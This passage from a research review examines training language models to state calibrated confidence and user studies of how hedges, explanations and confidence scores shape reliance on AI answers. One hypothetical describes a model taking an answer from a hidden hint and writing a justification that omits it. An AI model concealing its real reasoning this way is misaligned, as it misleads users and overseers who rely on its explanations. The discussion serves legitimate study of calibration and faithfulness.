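|---|---|---|
| Correctness and calibration | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Correctness only | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The written analysis helped a little in both cases, but changing the reward made a far larger difference. Most of the improvement remained when the model gave no account of its uncertainty. When the model wrote several analyses of the same answer, its stated confidence usually varied little. This consistency is good in a confidence score, but it could also mean that the score doesn't depend much on the content of the analysis.

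On mathematics, the analyses were often generic and had little to do with the steps of the solution. Damani and colleagues tried to fix this by first training the model on 500 analyses by DeepSeek-R1. The AUROC of stated confidence on mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. As with SaySelf, the model was also learning to give another model's reasons for doubt.

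So this training can make a confidence score trustworthy without making the text around it explanatory. The effect of calibration training in Yang and colleagues' study also suggests this.

### Adding confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, train models to state their confidence in the reasoning, $c_r$, as well as in the answer, $c_a$. The reward is that of Damani and colleagues minus a further penalty. For a right answer, the penalty is proportional to $(c_a - c_r)^2$, which encourages the two confidences to match. For a wrong answer, it is proportional to $c_r^2$, which encourages low confidence in the reasoning.

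Compared with the reward of Damani and colleagues, this reduced Qwen3 8B's calibration error on unfamiliar tasks from 0.22 to 0.17, raised its AUROC from 0.66 to 0.69, and slightly improved its accuracy. Lee and Lee also report that, after training, the model's confidence in its reasoning better matched the quality of that reasoning. A language model judged the quality, and they warn that such judgments can contain errors.

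The reward does not depend on whether the reasoning is right. For the same confidence in the reasoning, $c_r$, a chain with one slip in its last line incurs the same penalty as a chain that is nonsense throughout. In effect, $c_r$ becomes a second estimate of whether the answer is right.

The extra penalty also means that the model no longer gets the highest expected reward by stating its true confidence. For example, if both penalties had an illustrative weight of 1 and an answer had an 80% chance of being right, the model would do best by stating about 69% confidence in the answer and 55% in the reasoning. Smaller weights would reduce this bias. The measured calibration still improved, so the effect may not matter much for models that start out overconfident.

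### Confidence before and after the chain

*CALIBER* trains a model to state its confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. During training, the model attempts each problem 32 times. The target for its confidence before reasoning is the share of those attempts that succeed, so if 20 succeed, the target is 0.625 on every attempt. The target for its confidence after answering is 1 if that attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed.

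For a 7-billion-parameter model, the second number had a calibration error of 0.028 on mathematics problems, compared with 0.059 for the best method that used only one number. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the advantage was negligible (0.022 against 0.023). Swapping the two targets made little difference to the smaller model on mathematics, but it raised the error on unfamiliar questions, for example from 0.082 to 0.128 on trivia.

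The change between the two numbers is the interesting part for a reader, because the chain may show what caused it. In one problem, 196 people have the flu after two rounds of infection, and the task is to find how many people each person infects per round. The 7-billion-parameter model began with 80% confidence. It set up the equation $1 + x + x^2 = 196$, found that no whole number solves it, guessed 14 and ended at 30%. The right equation is $(1+x)^2 = 196$, which gives 13. The model never found its mistake, but the chain makes its drop in confidence easy to understand.

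On average, the smaller model's confidence on mathematics problems rose from 0.785 to 0.835 when its answer was right and fell from 0.626 to 0.545 when it was wrong. The larger model's changes are harder to interpret. On graduate-level science questions, its confidence began at about 0.89 whether or not it went on to answer correctly, then dropped to 0.648 for right answers and 0.504 for wrong ones. Most of that drop seems to correct initial confidence that was too high for right and wrong answers alike. A reader who saw confidence fall from 0.89 to 0.65 might look for a flaw in the chain of thought when there was none.

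### Which gap each method closes

The methods differ in what they bring into agreement:

| Method | What training brings together | Gap it narrows |
|---|---|---|
| Eikema and colleagues | Hedges and agreement among samples | Wording gap, in answers to factual questions |
| CoRA | Probability of the answer and judged support | Support gap, as a judge model sees it |
| Damani and colleagues | Stated confidence and correctness | Neither directly |
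| Lee and Lee | The same, plus the model's rating of its own reasoning | Neither directly |
| *CALIBER* | Two stated confidences and two measures of success | Neither directly |

The last three methods instead address whether the number is accurate, which matters more to many users than either gap. They could also help indirectly, since a model that accurately estimates its chances of being right has useful information to express in words. But none of them rewards a model for choosing the right hedges or for giving reasons that justify its confidence.

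A chain of thought can be unfaithful even when both gaps are closed. Suppose a model takes answer B from a hidden hint, with an internal confidence of 0.95, but writes a textbook argument for B that doesn't mention the hint. If the wording has a decisiveness of 0.95 and a judge gives the argument a support score of 0.95, both gaps are zero, but the reader still doesn't know why the model chose B.

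## How people use confidence and explanations together

The fifth question is whether people judge a model's answers more accurately when they see its confidence along with its reasoning. The argument that stating uncertainty is part of explaining depends on the answer, because it assumes that seeing a system's uncertainty helps users predict when it will fail.

Studies often merge three outcomes: how much people trust a model, how often they rely on its right answers, and how often they rely on its wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and its users accept 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong. They accept 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. If a warning lowers both acceptance rates to 70%, they accept 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones. They avoid 4 mistakes but also reject 16 more right answers. A useful warning would mainly reduce reliance on wrong answers.

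### What people infer from an explanation alone

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. In the first experiment, 122 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They never saw the model's confidence, and most lacked the expertise to check the answers.

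GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. All three models are now old. Internal confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen letter or, for trivia, to "true" when judging its own answer. Each cell below gives the calibration error, then the AUROC. The last column comes from a later test of wording that matched internal confidence.

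| Model | Internal confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 / 0.751 | 0.264 / 0.589 | 0.150 / 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 / 0.746 | 0.291 / 0.602 | 0.225 / 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 / 0.781 | 0.165 / 0.593 | 0.111 / 0.689 |

Readers given ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence distinguished them fairly well. The explanations therefore conveyed little of that confidence to readers.

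Readers were also overconfident on the multiple-choice questions, but the way the questions were selected may have exaggerated the calibration error. Steyvers and colleagues spread them across all levels of the model's internal confidence, so many had low internal confidence. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A reader who expected 85% accuracy would have seemed overconfident by 22 percentage points. This objection doesn't apply to AUROC, which depends only on ranking.

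A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations. Readers had more confidence in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and the least confidence in answers with no reasons. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons.

Being confident in an answer is different from acting on it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people gave the same answer as a fictional model called Theta. The 308 participants answered factual questions with two possible answers. The researchers varied whether Theta was right and whether it gave an explanation or links to sources. The explanations offered reasons supporting the answer, not an account of how Theta had reached it.

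| What Theta gave | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often agreed with wrong answers, partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people got wrong unaided. Explanations made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike. Sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, even though people opened a link in only 22% to 28% of cases.

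People could sometimes use the content of an explanation to catch a mistake. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People relied less on these answers than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or with none. However, the contradictions arose by chance on just three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

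### What hedges do

People respond strongly to a model's expressions of certainty. In a simulated trivia task reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people relied on answers 4% of the time when they were introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The middle two phrases mean much the same, so a developer can't assume that people will read a phrase as intended. But all the percentages the paper lists are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so the exact differences are uncertain.

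*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment by some of the researchers behind the Theta study, tested how hedges affect decisions. In it, 404 people each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. One group saw no hedges. In the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, which was first-person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but") and impersonal for the other (such as "It's not clear, but"). A fourth group had no AI system, and nearly all its members searched the internet instead.

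First-person hedges raised participants' accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. With impersonal hedges it was 67.9%, and the improvement was not statistically significant. An exploratory analysis separated the system's right answers from its wrong ones. Since the questions had only two possible answers, its results can be converted into rates of agreement with the system:

| What people saw | Agreed when the system was right | Agreed when the system was wrong |
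|---|---|---|
| No hedges in any answer | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |
| No AI system (gave the same answer anyway) | 77.9% | 35.3% |

Within each group, hedges reduced reliance on wrong answers more than on right ones, even though Kim and colleagues had placed the hedges at random and they gave no information about which answers were wrong. The hedges probably led people to check the answers, which could reveal mistakes. In the first-person group, the share who reported searching the internet rose from 23% for answers without a hedge to 34% for answers with one.

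Accurately placed hedges should do better. If every wrong answer had an impersonal hedge and no right answer did, and people reacted as in the table, their accuracy would be about 71%. With the hedges only on right answers, it would be about 58%. So hedges that poorly match correctness, which are common in reasoning models' chains of thought, could do harm. Even 71% is no better than the accuracy of the group without the AI system, though the system was wrong half the time, which is unusually often for an assistant.

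Hedges affected trust and reliance differently. First-person hedges lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, but barely changed how trustworthy they thought it was (3.90 against 3.86). Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on either measure. Measuring only trust could therefore have hidden the improvement in decisions, or made the reduced willingness to use the system look like a failure.

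### Matching the wording to internal confidence

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues worded each response to present the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer. They assigned these levels without regard to the model's internal confidence. They then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to agree. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings of "not sure" responses when internal confidence was at most 0.65, "sure" responses when it was above 0.75, and "somewhat sure" responses when it was in between.

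With matched wording, readers' AUROC rose from about 0.60 to between 0.65 and 0.69, and their calibration error fell for all three models. Some of this gain arose because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cutoffs that gave the best results on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUROC was 0.649 and the calibration error 0.203, so a little over half the improvement remained. Another experiment, with 81 people and more varied hedges, gave similar results.

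Still, no participant used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence. The effect might be larger in practice if people learned that the hedges were reliable, or smaller if they stopped noticing them.

In the multiple-choice experiments, matched wording improved participants' judgments of the model's answers but did not make their own answers more accurate. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one. People in the medical experiment could look things up, which probably explains why hedges improved their answers.

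The reasons in the hedged explanations also had little to do with why the model was unsure. Steyvers and colleagues produced these explanations by telling the model to explain why it was not sure. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When told to be unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, although they were stuck together. Matching made the explanations' level of certainty fit the model's internal confidence, but the model had invented the doubts on request. Readers can therefore become better at judging answers without learning anything about how the model reached them.

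### Explaining why the model is uncertain

A more faithful account of the model's uncertainty might help people more than a number. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this with CLUE, the method that traces uncertainty to agreements and conflicts in the evidence. They had 208 people assess eight claims using a language model's verdict, a certainty percentage and two evidence documents. One group also read CLUE's explanation of the uncertainty, another read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read only a restatement of the verdict and certainty. For each claim, people chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

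| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to reliance or trust. People used the verdict more often when certainty was high (62.6%) than when it was low (46.5%). This couldn't help them, because Warren and colleagues had chosen claims for which high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones. Every group also saw the certainty as a percentage. The experiment shows that people respond to certainty and that explaining it added little, but it doesn't show whether an accurate percentage would have helped.

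The percentage was also easy to misread. For a claim about windmills, the model's verdict was "False" with a certainty of 31%. This figure was based on entropy. It can't be the probability the model gave to "False", which must be at least 50% because the model preferred it to the only other verdict. If the certainty was 1 minus the entropy as a share of its maximum, for example, that probability would have been about 82%. Someone who took 31% as the chance that the verdict was right would have concluded that the claim was probably true.

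Participants reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions, the model's explanations in 52% and its certainty in 31%. But explanations partly replaced checking, since only 55% to 57% of people who had one opened both documents for every claim, compared with 83% of those who didn't. Checking less didn't measurably worsen their decisions. Some participants said they had spotted errors in the model's logic by reading the explanations, while others found the uncertainty explanations contradictory and confusing.

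### Uncertainty that people don't know how to use

Some evidence from outside language models suggests that people may want explanations of uncertainty even if they don't benefit from them. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a scheduling tool with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom were ward managers or their assistants. The tool forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. One version put a shaded band around the forecast, with a wider band meaning more uncertainty.

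Many participants misread the uncertainty band. When asked for the most uncertain day, they often chose the day when the band was highest rather than widest, even after reading a note on how to interpret it. The band also lowered participants' average confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. Lower confidence would be appropriate if the forecasts were unreliable, but the researchers had drawn the bands by hand to suit the tasks, so the study can't show whether the drop was appropriate.

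One participant, a ward manager or nurse, asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another suggested scheduling spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict. Nine participants wanted explanations in the forecast view, and one wondered why absences were easier to predict on some days than on others. An explanation might answer that question, but Rollwagen and colleagues didn't test this because they studied uncertainty and explanations in separate parts of the experiment.

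In the other part, participants received six suggested changes to a schedule, with or without reasons. They accepted about 4.5 suggestions either way. Eye tracking showed that they spent 65% of their viewing time on the schedule itself when they were given reasons, and 73% when they were not. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the explanations reassured people instead of helping them evaluate the advice. With only 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect on acceptance.

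A display of uncertainty can also increase trust for a bad reason. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025), 196 people rated programs that recognize handwritten digits. A group of 100 saw maps of the images that each of two programs was certain or uncertain about, with a few examples. They put more trust in the program that had fewer uncertain images and whose uncertain examples looked badly written. When asked what had decided their trust, 36 cited the number of uncertain images and 29 cited the examples. The number is a poor basis for trust, because a program may report little uncertainty simply because it is overconfident. The examples are a more sensible basis, since they show that the program was uncertain about images that are hard to read.

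People who saw the maps were no more satisfied with the explanation than people who saw only accuracy figures, and they did not trust it more. Newen and colleagues call a difference in mistrust significant, but its p-value of 0.070 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. They collected only ratings and did not measure reliance.

### Which outcomes confidence improves

The best-supported benefit of showing uncertainty is that people rely less on wrong answers. This benefit depends on their having something better to rely on, such as an internet search or their own knowledge. There is no good evidence that showing confidence increases reliance on right answers. Hedges tend to reduce that reliance slightly, whereas explanations and sources increase it. Trust is a poor measure of success, because whether it should rise or fall depends on how reliable the system is.

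People also judge more accurately whether an answer is right when a model's wording matches its internal confidence, at least in simulation. Among these experiments with language models, only the simulation used a confidence signal that tracked correctness. The signal in the medical and fact-checking experiments was uninformative by design, so they are useful for studying how people react to uncertainty but provide little evidence of how much a well-calibrated model could help them.

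None of these experiments showed people a chain of thought with and without confidence scores, either for the whole answer or for each step. The explanations were mostly short justifications of an answer the model had already given. A chain from a reasoning model is usually much longer, and length alone made readers more confident, so readers might trust an answer with a long chain despite a low confidence score. Scores for each step might prevent this by directing readers to the steps most worth checking, if the scores correctly identify the weak ones.

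A direct test would give people the same answers in five forms: alone, with confidence, with a chain of thought, with both, and with a chain that includes a confidence for each step. The confidence would have to come from the model and be reasonably accurate, and participants would need some way to check the answers. Suppose people accept 85% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones when they see only the confidence, but 90% and 60% when they also see the chain. The chain would then have made people more likely to accept answers but worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.
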